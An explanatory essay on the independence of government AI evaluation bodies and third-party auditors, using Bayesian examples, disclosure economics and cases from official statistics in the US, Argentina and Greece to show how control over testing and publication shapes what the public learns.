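# How independent are government AI evaluation bodies and third-party auditors?

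## Who evaluates AI models, and what would make them independent?

An AI model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. The evaluator gives the model tasks, records what it does and scores the result. Some evaluations test AI agents, which are models that work through many steps without a person prompting each one. An evaluator might ask an agent to book a flight, then check whether it made the right booking. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, so an agent could make a huge mistake along the way and still pass (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

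*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a third party, with deep access to non-public information, verifying a leading AI company's safety and security claims and measuring its systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor might confirm the company's figure for the computing power it used in training, or check whether it handled a new model according to its own safety policy. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to undergo an annual audit on catastrophic risk (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

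Audits and evaluations overlap, since an auditor may run evaluations as part of the job. But an audit judges whether a company meets a standard, so someone must write the standard first. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, said that AI audits would need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. An evaluation can be done without such criteria. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the country's new testing institute would not designate any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions.

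### Four kinds of body

AI developers test their own models extensively. In 2023 the UK government wrote that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top AI companies and that outsiders could not verify the results. Government evaluation bodies and third-party auditors have emerged in response.

State evaluation institutes are government bodies that test AI models. The British one, UK AISI, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Both countries belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice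 Document* (2026) lists the other members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore.

Private third parties are firms and non-profits that are neither the developer nor its customer, such as SecureBio, which tests unreleased models for biosecurity risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines the term more narrowly. It puts a developer's contractors in a separate "second-party" class and values third parties because they lack commercial and contractual ties to the developer. But people often call a firm a third party even when the developer pays it, so the label alone doesn't show who funds the firm's work.

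Statistics agencies and government research units have faced a similar problem for much longer, because their work can embarrass the institutions that fund them. Statistics agencies publish numbers that voters use to judge governments. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, reports unemployment and inflation, and the president picks its commissioner. Government research units analyse policy for the people who make it. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost, and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility forecasts the public finances and judges whether the government is on course to meet its own fiscal targets.

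| Kind of body | Example | Who appoints the head | Who pays | Who grants access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics agency | US Bureau of Labor Statistics | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | Employers and households, mostly on a voluntary basis |
| Government research unit | US Congressional Budget Office | The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate | Congress | Federal agencies, under the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 |
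| Government research unit | UK Office for Budget Responsibility | The chancellor, with the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee | The Treasury | Government departments, under the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 |
| State evaluation institute | UK AISI | Its parent ministry | The UK government | Developers, voluntarily |
| State evaluation institute | The US centre (CAISSI) | The Commerce Department | The US government | Developers, under voluntary agreements |
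| Private third party | SecureBio and similar bodies | The organisation itself | Donors or developers, depending on the body and the job | The developer |

The Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* covered the appointment of the US centre's acting director from within the Commerce Department, and FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's voluntary agreements. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

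AI evaluators differ from statisticians in the last column. If one employer ignores a survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics still has thousands of other answers, but an evaluator can't test an unreleased model if the developer refuses, because the model sits on the developer's servers. Car safety testing, which ABC News offers as a comparison, avoids this problem because a government laboratory can crash a car that any customer can buy. So a state institute with a secure budget and a well-protected director may still need the cooperation of the company it tests.

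### Independent of whom?

Institutional placement means who appoints a body's head, who funds it, who gives it access and who can stop its reports. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and writes the standards for government auditors, uses the term "structural threat" for the danger that an audit body's position within government will affect its ability to work and report objectively. The obvious case is an audit office that answers to the people it audits.

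AI evaluators can face pressure from politicians, developers and other funders. A minister who wants AI investment, or who has already told the public that a risk is overblown, has reason to dislike certain findings from an institute in his own department. The company being tested has more direct reasons to dislike them, and usually more direct ways to influence them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that frontier developers largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* says philanthropy fills part of the funding gap but is unpredictable and insufficient. GAO treats heavy dependence on income from one audited body as a threat to an auditor's judgement, and heavy dependence on one donor with strong views about AI probably carries a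 similar risk.

Protection from one of these does not protect an evaluator from the others. The UK government saw a role for the state in providing evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". UK AISI fits that description well on funding, since taxpayers pay for it, but much less well on access, because the companies share their models voluntarily.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) includes this second kind of dependence in its definition. Under that definition, an evaluation is independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure (computing power, model access, data, money). The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over time. Freedom to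 publish and secure means of testing are separate requirements, and an evaluator can have either without the other.

Adan and colleagues give the example of a 2025 joint exercise by state institutes. Kenyan researchers built test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing and analysis, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who controlled test design but not infrastructure were never more than partially independent. Twelve projects is a small sample, and the result follows partly from their definition, which counts secure access to infrastructure as a component of independence. They also coded philanthropic grants as money under the evaluator's own control, which is a generous assumption about donors.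 Still, the distinction between controlling test design and controlling infrastructure is useful, because an institute's name on a joint report doesn't show whether it could have done the work alone.

### On paper and in practice

Formal independence is protection written into law, contract or charter. GAO's standards describe forms it can take for a government auditor. The legislature may appoint the audit organization's head and have the power to remove them. Statutes may bar the audited body from abolishing the auditor or interfering with the scope and timing of its work or the content of its reports. The auditor may have sole authority over its staff.

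An evaluation body is independent in practice if it chooses its own tests and publishes unwelcome results. This can change even when the law does not. Congress requires the US Education Department's statistical and research arm to publish *The Condition of Education* by 1 June each year. That duty did not change, but the 2025 edition came out in May 2026. Higher Ed Dive's *Shrinking of Education Department research arm puts mission at risk, GAO says* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) attributed the delay to the department's cancellation of a contract that affected the report and to the loss of staff at its statistics centre, which shrank from 104 people to 12 in a year.

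A body with little formal protection may also behave quite independently. SecureBio has no statutory protection, yet it says it has released public reports on its pre-release assessments independently of the developers, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is SecureBio's own account, and it promises further reports only "when necessary and helpful", which leaves it considerable discretion. But judging a body's independence still requires looking beyond its charter to what it has published and whether anyone powerful would have preferred it not to.

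### Why independence is not accuracy

An independent evaluator can still be incompetent. For example, one that scores an AI agent only on the final flight booking will misjudge the agent, whoever pays the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside auditing, concede that third parties without conflicts of interest often lack the access they need to assess risk. In 2024 NTIA went further and judged companies' internal evaluations "more mature and robust" than independent ones. Would-be auditors had reason to object, because the comments NTIA cited for this came mostly from business and technology trade groups. The judgement is also more than two years old. Still, people inside a company do have an advantage, because they can see data, logs and unreleased versions that an outsider may never get.

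An evaluator that isn't independent can still be right. UK AISI and the US centre depend on developers for access to unreleased models, but Brundage and colleagues credit their testing with finding safety problems that the developers addressed before release.

Dependence is likely to push an evaluator's errors in one direction. A careless evaluator may overstate a danger as easily as miss it, but one that fears losing its access or budget has a reason to err towards whoever controls them. More reports from evaluators in the same position won't cancel out that bias. GAO therefore asks auditors for independence of mind, which is actual freedom from compromising influence. Readers can't check that, but they can check the other thing GAO asks for, independence in appearance, which is the absence of circumstances that would make a reasonable, informed outsider doubt the auditor's independence.

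### Seven control points

A control point is a step in an evaluation, from choosing what to test to publishing the result, at which an outsider can change what the public learns without falsifying anything. AI evaluators face seven of them. GAO's examples of undue influence on auditors cover most of them, from interference with the scope of the work to the power to overrule auditors on what goes in the report.

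1. Choice of what to test: whoever sets the agenda can keep an awkward risk, or a favoured company's model, off it.
2. Access to the model: a developer can refuse it, withdraw it, or offer a form of it too limited to reveal the behaviour in question.
3. Test design: whoever picks the tasks, the scoring rule or the time allowed can make a dangerous ability hard to detect.
4. Interpretation: whoever words the conclusions can make the same score look alarming or reassuring by choosing what to compare it with.
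5. Clearance, meaning approval that a report needs before publication: the person who gives it can block the report, demand cuts, or let through only the welcome ones.
6. Timing of release: whoever sets the date can hold a finding back until the product has launched or the vote has passed.
7. The body's own budget and staffing: whoever controls these can starve the evaluator, replace its head or leave the post empty.

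An elected government is entitled to use these powers to set priorities for a public laboratory. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the renamed US centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and would investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). By setting these priorities before any test had begun, the government also made the centre less likely to investigate other questions.

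Control over one part of an evaluation often brings control over others. If a developer only lets an evaluator send prompts and read the answers, it rules out every test that requires access to the model's internal workings, no matter who nominally designs the tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore recommends that the two sides agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer can't narrow them once the evaluator starts to follow up a worrying result.

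## What can a reader infer from a report that someone else could have stopped?

Someone who controls one of these steps can mislead the public with true reports alone, and a reader can work out how far by using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. To apply it to a test result, the reader estimates how likely that result was if the model is dangerous and how likely it was if the model isn't. Both probabilities change when an outsider can weaken the test or stop the report.

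### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. They are not estimates of how many AI models are dangerous or how well anyone tests them.

Suppose 30% of new models are dangerous, and an evaluator's test flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. A flag is an adverse result, and a pass is a favourable one.

Out of 1,000 models, 300 are dangerous, and the test flags 240 of them and misses 60. Of the 700 safe models, it wrongly flags 70 and passes 630. So the evaluator has 310 adverse results (31%) and 690 favourable ones. If it publishes them all, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model with a favourable result is dangerous anyway:

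P(dangerous | favourable) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.69 = 8.7%

After an adverse result, the chance is 240 out of 310, or 77.4%.

Suppose a minister or a developer stops half of the adverse reports, chosen at random. The public sees 155 adverse results and 690 favourable ones, so only 18.3% of published results are adverse, and anyone who counts the reports will think that models are safer than they are. Readers also learn nothing about the 155 models whose reports were stopped, of which 120 are dangerous. But each favourable report is as reliable as before, with an 8.7% chance that the model is dangerous, because nobody has interfered with the tests or the favourable results.

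If readers know that the evaluator tested a model but see no report, they can infer that the result was adverse, since nobody stops favourable reports. The chance that the model is dangerous is therefore 77.4%, the same as if they had seen the result.

Suppose instead that the evaluator tests only half of all models and readers can't tell which half. Add a second thousand models that nobody tests, of which 300 are dangerous. Now 1,155 models have no report, and 420 of them (36.4%) are dangerous. By stopping an adverse report, the minister or developer lowers the reader's estimate from 77.4% to 36.4%, not far above the 30% the reader started with. Even if they stopped every adverse report, a model without a report would have only a 41.2% chance of being dangerous.

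In the final case, the evaluator again tests every model and publishes every result, but its access is so restricted that the test catches only 40% of dangerous models. The test then passes 180 dangerous models along with the 630 safe ones. A model with a favourable result has a 22.2% chance of being dangerous (180 out of 810), even though nobody has stopped a report.

| Arrangement | Adverse share of published results | Chance of danger after a favourable report | Chance of danger after silence |
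|---|---|---|---|
| All models tested, everything published | 31% | 8.7% | No silence |
| All models tested, half of adverse results withheld | 18.3% | 8.7% | 77.4% |
| Half of models tested, half of adverse results withheld, readers can't tell which models were tested | 18.3% | 8.7% | 36.4% |
| All models tested with restricted access, everything published | 19% | 22.2% | No silence |

### Biased testing and selective publication

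Withholding half of the adverse results and restricting the evaluator's access produce almost the same public record, in which about one published result in five is adverse. Withholding results hides some of the adverse reports but leaves the favourable ones sound, whereas restricting access biases the testing and makes the favourable reports themselves less reliable. Economists also distinguish choosing what to learn from choosing what to reveal. In most economic models of disclosure, the sender's information is fixed from the start. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) instead models a sender who initially knows no more than anyone else and privately decides what to find out before communicating.

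Withholding and restricted access also need different remedies. A guaranteed right to publish would end the withholding in the example, but it would not fix the restricted access, because the evaluator never obtained the adverse results. Unless readers know about the restriction, they will go on believing that a favourable report means 8.7% when it means 22.2%. This is a good reason for evaluators to state what access they received and what limits they met. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* includes this information in even the shorter of its two formats for public reports.

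A second evaluator with better access could also expose a weak test, but readers rarely have a second result to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in set-up could explain many of these gaps without any bias, but a lone score still deserves less trust than readers tend to give it.

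### When readers can infer bad news from silence

In the example, withholding a result achieves nothing if readers know the test took place. Economists proved a more general version in 1981, for sellers who know the quality of their goods and can keep quiet about it but can't lie.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty, since with three apples he could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst quality that fits what the seller has told them, so his best policy is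 to tell them everything.

The same reasoning would apply to a safety test with five grades. Developers with the top grade publish it. Readers then infer that any developer who stays silent got the second grade or worse, so those with the second grade publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only developers with the bottom grade have nothing to gain by publishing.

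Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News*, using a persuasion game in which a salesman can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. Because he can always reveal everything, he will never choose a report that makes buyers think worse of the product than the full data would. Rational buyers are right on average, so if no product ever looks worse than it is, none can look better than it is either. The salesman therefore conceals nothing that would change buyers' opinion of the product.

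Milgrom also considers buyers who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that any he left out are no better than the worst he included. Readers of a two-page summary of a long evaluation could sensibly assume the same about the results it omits, at least if the developer had a say in what went into the summary.

Grossman asked whether the law should require sellers to disclose what they know or only forbid them to lie. His result suggests that forbidding lies is enough if disclosure costs nothing, buyers can verify what is disclosed, and buyers know what information the seller has. If AI evaluation met those conditions, power over publication would matter much less than it does.

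Many people don't infer that withheld information is likely to be unfavourable. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player held private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. People who read about AI tests rarely get such feedback, because they rarely learn what a missing result was.

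This makes a bare announcement that an outside review took place riskier than it looks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses exit clauses, which let a developer block an evaluator's findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the review. It warns that readers may take the developer's participation as a sign that its practices are adequate, when in theory they should treat a blocked report as bad news. The experiment suggests that the warning is right.

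### When silence has an innocent explanation

Milgrom recognised that his result depends on buyers being able to verify that a seller has reported everything he knows. He suggested a model in which buyers can't tell how much data the seller has, but didn't work it out. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied the related question of why company managers withhold earnings forecasts that would move the share price but wouldn't help a competitor.

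One of Dye's answers was that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu explain in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) that an uninformed manager can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to be uninformed. Investors mark down a silent company only a little, because it might be hiding bad news or might have no forecast. Managers whose news is worse than the resulting estimate stay quiet. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) likewise finds that, across several later models, unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender can't prove that they have none.

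The 36.4% in the worked example has the same cause. Models with withheld results are hard to distinguish from models that nobody tested, and they become harder to spot as the number of untested models grows. If the evaluator tested one model in ten and half of the adverse results were withheld, a model with no published result would have a 30.8% chance of being dangerous, and readers would learn almost nothing from the silence.

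AI evaluation seems to fit Dye's model much better than Grossman's. The collection Reuel and colleagues assembled covers fewer than 3% of the possible combinations of AI model and benchmark. Most of the missing results surely weren't withheld, since nobody would run every benchmark on every model, but with so many gaps, a withheld result is hard to notice.

The problem also arises inside a published report. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, noted in its Frontier Risk Report that it had removed some supporting context without marking each omission. When a redaction is visible, readers at least know that something is missing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators also state whether any redaction is material to their conclusions.

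### Why test lists and release dates matter

An evaluator can make a missing report informative by announcing in advance which models it will test. In the example, a public list raises the chance that a model is dangerous, given that no report appears, from 36.4% to 77.4%, even though no additional results are published. Whoever stopped the report then gains nothing from attentive readers and has to explain why it is missing.

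The evaluator has to publish the list of models it will test before testing starts. Otherwise, the person who blocked a report can also remove the model from the list. Researchers call this advance commitment preregistration. Reuel and colleagues include it in their standard for reporting evaluations, but leave it to separate registries because their own system fills in its records from published documents, and an abandoned test that nobody announced may leave none.

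If a list of planned reports has no dates, readers can't tell whether a missing report is blocked or just late, and an official who wants to bury it can let it stay "late" for a year. If the evaluator sets a date for each report, readers can start drawing conclusions the day after it passes. Statistics agencies' release calendars have this effect. When an evaluator without a calendar goes quiet, as the US centre did when it halted publication, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has stopped testing or only stopped publishing.

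Lists and dates have drawbacks. A developer may not want the public to know that it has an unreleased model ready for testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also points out that a predictable schedule of reviews gives a developer time to tidy its documents and influence how its staff behave. Fixing the publication date but not the inspection date would prevent some of this preparation. Neither a list nor a date addresses biased testing, because a developer can restrict access and still let every report appear on time.

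### What the example leaves out

In the example, people stop reports only because the results are unwelcome, but evaluators sometimes have good security reasons to withhold material. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a paper on testing whether users can get round a model's safeguards, warns that publishing the exact prompts could make misuse easier. Publishing them could also spoil the test, because developers might train later models on them.

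If security officers held back one report in ten whatever the result, readers could infer nothing about the model from a missing report. In practice, officers are more likely to hold back alarming reports, because a recipe for misuse is most sensitive when it works. A missing report should therefore worry readers about the model as much as if a minister had blocked the same reports to avoid embarrassment, although the motive matters for judging the minister.

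Economists usually treat a reason of this kind as a cost of disclosure. In Bertomeu and colleagues' model, a sender publishes news if its value, minus the cost of publishing, is at least the value outsiders would infer from silence. Only the sender knows the cost. If the cost is always either zero or infinite, the model becomes Dye's, because outsiders can't distinguish a sender who has no news from one who could never publish it. So genuine reasons for secrecy make it harder to identify people who withhold for worse ones. The compromise in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* is to publish aggregate results and let authorised reviewers see the details. That would remove most of this difficulty, since security concerns about the prompts rarely justify hiding the overall results.

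The example also assumes that the evaluator tests a random selection of models. If developers can choose when to invite a review, they may be more willing when they expect to pass. Suppose that 20% of the models they submit are dangerous, compared with 40% of those they keep back. If half of the adverse results are withheld, the chance that a model is dangerous when the evaluator is silent is then 42.9% instead of 36.4%.

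In the example, readers know the test's error rates and that the person stopping reports wants models to look safe. Real readers often know neither. A government might prefer alarming findings about a rival country's model, and if it blocked only the favourable reports, the absence of a report would be evidence that the model is safe.

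## How are official statistics protected from politicians, and when does that fail?

Official statisticians have spent decades defending the control points that AI evaluators now have to worry about. The US monthly jobs report shows most of their defences. A weak report can hurt a president, and the White House sees each one before the public does.

The rules for this report came out of a political dispute. In 1971 the Nixon administration was widely criticized for how it described some unemployment figures on the day they were released. Congress began monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 3 to govern the release of major economic indicators. OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive 4* recounts this history. Most of the current text of Directive No. 3 comes from OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive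 on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985).

### One jobs report, step by step

The jobs report combines two surveys. The Census Bureau interviews households for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and their answers give the unemployment rate. BLS itself surveys about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, with about 622,000 worksites in total. It asks how many people were on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. Manning and Mance, who both work at BLS, describe this payroll survey in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*.

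BLS settles its methods before anyone knows what results they will produce. Directive 3 requires it to announce any change in how it collects or analyses the data at least three monthly reports ahead, and to describe the change and its impact in the first report affected. A commissioner who disliked this month's number therefore couldn't openly switch to a more favourable formula for three months, and by then that formula might no longer produce a better number.

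BLS also fixes its release dates in advance, and the last report of each year must list the day and time of every report in the next. On 4 December 2026, Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), an automated relay of BLS data, already showed release dates up to 3 December 2027. BLS can move a date only in unforeseen circumstances, and it must explain the change as soon as it knows about it. An official who wanted to delay a bad number would therefore have to miss a date that banks already know.

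Career staff then compile the figures, usually after only 9 to 16 days of collecting answers. The commissioner, the only political appointee at BLS, has little chance to interfere at this stage. William Beach, whom Donald Trump appointed commissioner in his first term, said in August 2025 that the commissioner doesn't see the numbers until they are final and locked into the computer system. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the GDP figures, said in 2004 that the president received the figures only after its staff had approved them and prepared copies of the release.

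Directive 3 lets BLS send the figures to the president before publication, through the chair of his Council of Economic Advisers, as soon as they are available. Anyone else given the figures under embargo can get them no more than 30 minutes early. In practice, White House economic officials receive a copy on Thursday afternoon, sign confidentiality agreements and write a summary for the president, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump brushes off early posting of confidential jobs figures*.

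BLS publishes the report under its own name, normally at 8:30 on Friday morning. Other executive-branch employees must then wait thirty minutes before commenting publicly, so that the public hears from the statisticians first. The wait was an hour until OMB (2024) shortened it. When OMB reviewed the rule in 2019, the Council of Professional Associations on Federal Statistics argued for keeping the full hour. In its *Comments on Federal Register Notice FR Doc. 2019-07172 Filed 4-10-19*, the council said the wait matters more now that officials can bypass the press and speak directly to the public.

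The jobs figure BLS publishes on Friday isn't final. Late survey answers arrive for another six weeks, and BLS adds them in the next two monthly reports, along with new seasonal adjustments. For September 2026, BLS first reported a gain of 29,000 jobs. It raised the figure to 60,000 a month later (IndustryWeek, *October Jobs Report*, 2026) and cut it to 3,000 the month after that (RTTNews, *U.S. Employment Unexpectedly Dips By 6,000 Jobs In November*, 2026). BLS had committed to making both revisions before it collected any of the data, so the changes are not in themselves a sign that it was trying to help or hurt the president.

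Another check, possibly the strongest, is that BLS corrects its payroll count once a year against the unemployment insurance tax records that almost every US employer files. Anyone who falsified the monthly figures would eventually have to explain why they had drifted from the tax records, or falsify those records too.

### The rules, and who can bend them

Agencies can ask OMB for exceptions to Directive 3's rules on release dates, method changes, early access and revisions. This is a weakness because OMB, which wrote the rules, is a White House office and answers to the president.

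The UN Statistical Commission adopted the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Under these principles, statistical agencies should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds and are entitled to comment when someone misuses their figures. No court enforces the principles, and Argentina's government published false inflation figures for years while the country was a UN member.

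The European Statistics Code of Practice, which dates from 2005, gives the head of a national statistics office sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases. It also requires offices to announce release times in advance, and to limit, justify and publicise any early access. EU legislation now backs up the head's independence, but as the Greek case shows, a national court can still disagree about what the head was allowed to decide.

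In the United States, OMB's Directive 1 of 2014 required statistical agencies to be relevant and timely, accurate, and objective, and to keep respondents' data confidential. Congress wrote these duties into the Evidence Act of 2018. In October 2024 OMB issued a regulation, usually called the Trust Regulation, that also puts duties on the agencies' parent departments. *2026 Midyear Update*, a review for the American Statistical Association (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues 2026), quotes its central requirement that a parent department give its agency "sufficient autonomy to maintain its own standards" of quality. The agency also decides whether its products are good enough to publish. On paper this takes control of test design and clearance away from the department, but it does not protect the commissioner from being fired.

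Britain, unlike the United States, has a regulator for official statistics. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 set up the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament instead of a minister. Its regulatory arm checks official statistics against a code of practice and can withdraw their accreditation. The authority also publicly criticises ministers. In 2017 its chair, Sir David Norgrove, wrote to the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, accusing him of misusing official statistics by claiming that Britain would regain control of £350 million a week by leaving the EU.

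The regulator is not fully separate from the main producer of statistics, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), because the authority's board oversees both. The 2007 Act also let ministers set the rules on early access to statistics, and they allowed themselves up to 24 hours. The ONS ended early access to its own releases in July 2017.

### Argentina: replacing the statisticians

At the start of 2007 the Argentine government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. Guillermo Moreno, the domestic trade secretary, had been pressing INDEC over how it measured prices and wanted to know which shops it visited. Officials more loyal to the government took over the index, and reported inflation fell well below the price rises shoppers could see.

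The government had a financial motive as well as a political one. It had issued bonds whose payments rose with official inflation, so a lower figure saved it money.

The government used staffing to get control of INDEC's method, and the published figures were false. INDEC still issued an index every month, but a release calendar doesn't stop the people who keep to it from making up the figures.

In October 2007, Alberto Cavallo, then a graduate student at Harvard, began using software to record prices every day from the websites of large supermarkets in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. He combined the price changes into an index for each country and checked the official index against it. He published the results in 2013 as *Online and Official Price Indexes*.

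Between October 2007 and March 2011, Cavallo's price index for Argentina rose about 20% a year, while the official index rose about 8% a year. At those rates, groceries that cost 100 pesos at the start would cost about 187 pesos at the end by his measure and about 130 by the government's.

The study is convincing because its online indices roughly matched official inflation in the other four countries, in both level and main movements. Without those countries, the gap between Argentina's online and official inflation might have shown only that one supermarket's website is a poor sample of a national economy. Since the method worked elsewhere, the gap needed an explanation specific to Argentina. Some provincial statistics offices and private economists also found inflation far above the official rate.

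In 2011 Argentina's government fined private consultancies for publishing their own inflation estimates, which provided a check on the official figures. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, then began announcing an average of the private estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data in February 2013 and lifted the censure only in November 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the inflation index.

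Cavallo needed nobody's permission, because the prices were on public websites. Evaluators of unreleased AI models have no such way round a refusal.

### Greece: prosecuting the man who got it right

Greece had published false deficit figures before the prosecution. In October 2009 a newly elected government announced that the year's budget deficit would be about 12.5% of GDP, up from the previous official projection of 3.7%. The European Commission reported in January 2010 that Greek deficit data had suffered from deliberate misreporting and political interference as well as poor methods. By April the estimate for 2009 had risen to 13.6%.

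Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had worked at the IMF for two decades, took over Greece's reorganised statistics office, ELSTAT, in August 2010. That November he put the country's 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP. Part of the increase from the earlier estimate came from counting some loss-making state enterprises as part of the government, as European accounting rules required.

His opponents, including a member of ELSTAT's own board, said he had inflated the deficit to justify harsher austerity. In January 2013 prosecutors charged him with offences that could have carried a life sentence. Greek courts threw out the main case several times, but senior prosecutors kept getting it reopened until it ended in 2019.

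Georgiou was convicted on another charge, breach of duty. In 2017 an appeals court gave him a suspended two-year sentence because he had sent the November 2010 figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, without first putting them to a vote of his board. The European code gives that decision to the head of the national statistics office. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the proceedings had been unfair because Greece's highest criminal court had ignored his request to refer the question of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice.

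Georgiou came under pressure as head of ELSTAT after the figures were published, but nobody changed them. Outsiders could be fairly sure of this because Eurostat had gained new powers to inspect Greek accounts in 2010, had lifted its reservations about the data that November, and kept accepting ELSTAT's deficit figures throughout his term. Without Eurostat, readers abroad would have had only the conflicting accounts of Georgiou and a prosecutor to go on.

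The prosecution can still deter other officials. Anyone deciding whether to publish a figure that the whole country will hate now knows that the last official to do so spent most of a decade in court. Eurostat can check the figures that officials submit, but it will have more trouble noticing when they choose not to ask an awkward question.

### The United States: dismissing the commissioner

On 1 August 2025, BLS reported a gain of only 73,000 jobs for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000, according to the opinion column *UNEMPLOYMENT / RIGGED* (Lou, 2026). Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her of manipulating the report, but offered no evidence.

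Late survey responses and seasonal adjustments routinely change the previous two months' figures, though seldom by this much. If Beach's account is right, McEntarfer couldn't have rigged the number, because she saw it only once it was final. But the law gives the commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed", so the president could dismiss her without relying on the broader removal power at issue in the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision.

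Trump's first choice to replace her was E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of BLS, but Trump withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy commissioner, ran BLS for a year until the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto on 7 August 2026 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). The 51–47 vote also covered dozens of other nominees, so it shows little about senators' views of him. Matsumoto is an inflation expert who joined BLS in 2015, although he was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Trump picked him. He promised that career staff would have to approve any change to data or methods, and that BLS would announce each change in advance, along with the research behind it.

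The president used the same control point as the Argentine government, the power to replace the person in charge. The evidence so far is that the figures didn't change with the commissioner. Mutikani found no sign of manipulation, and BLS has kept publishing numbers that the White House can't have enjoyed:

- A few hours before the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, BLS published the largest downward revisions since the ones that cost McEntarfer her job.
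- On 4 December 2026 it reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. It also took 78,000 jobs off the two previous months, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).
- In January 2026 its figures showed that the economy had added 584,000 jobs in 2025, as CBS News reported. By December it had revised this to an average of 9,700 a month, the figure in Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). That makes about 116,000 for the year, so four-fifths of the original gain has gone.

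The third item is the strongest evidence that the agency was not trying to please the president, because it erased most of the reported job growth from his first year back in office.

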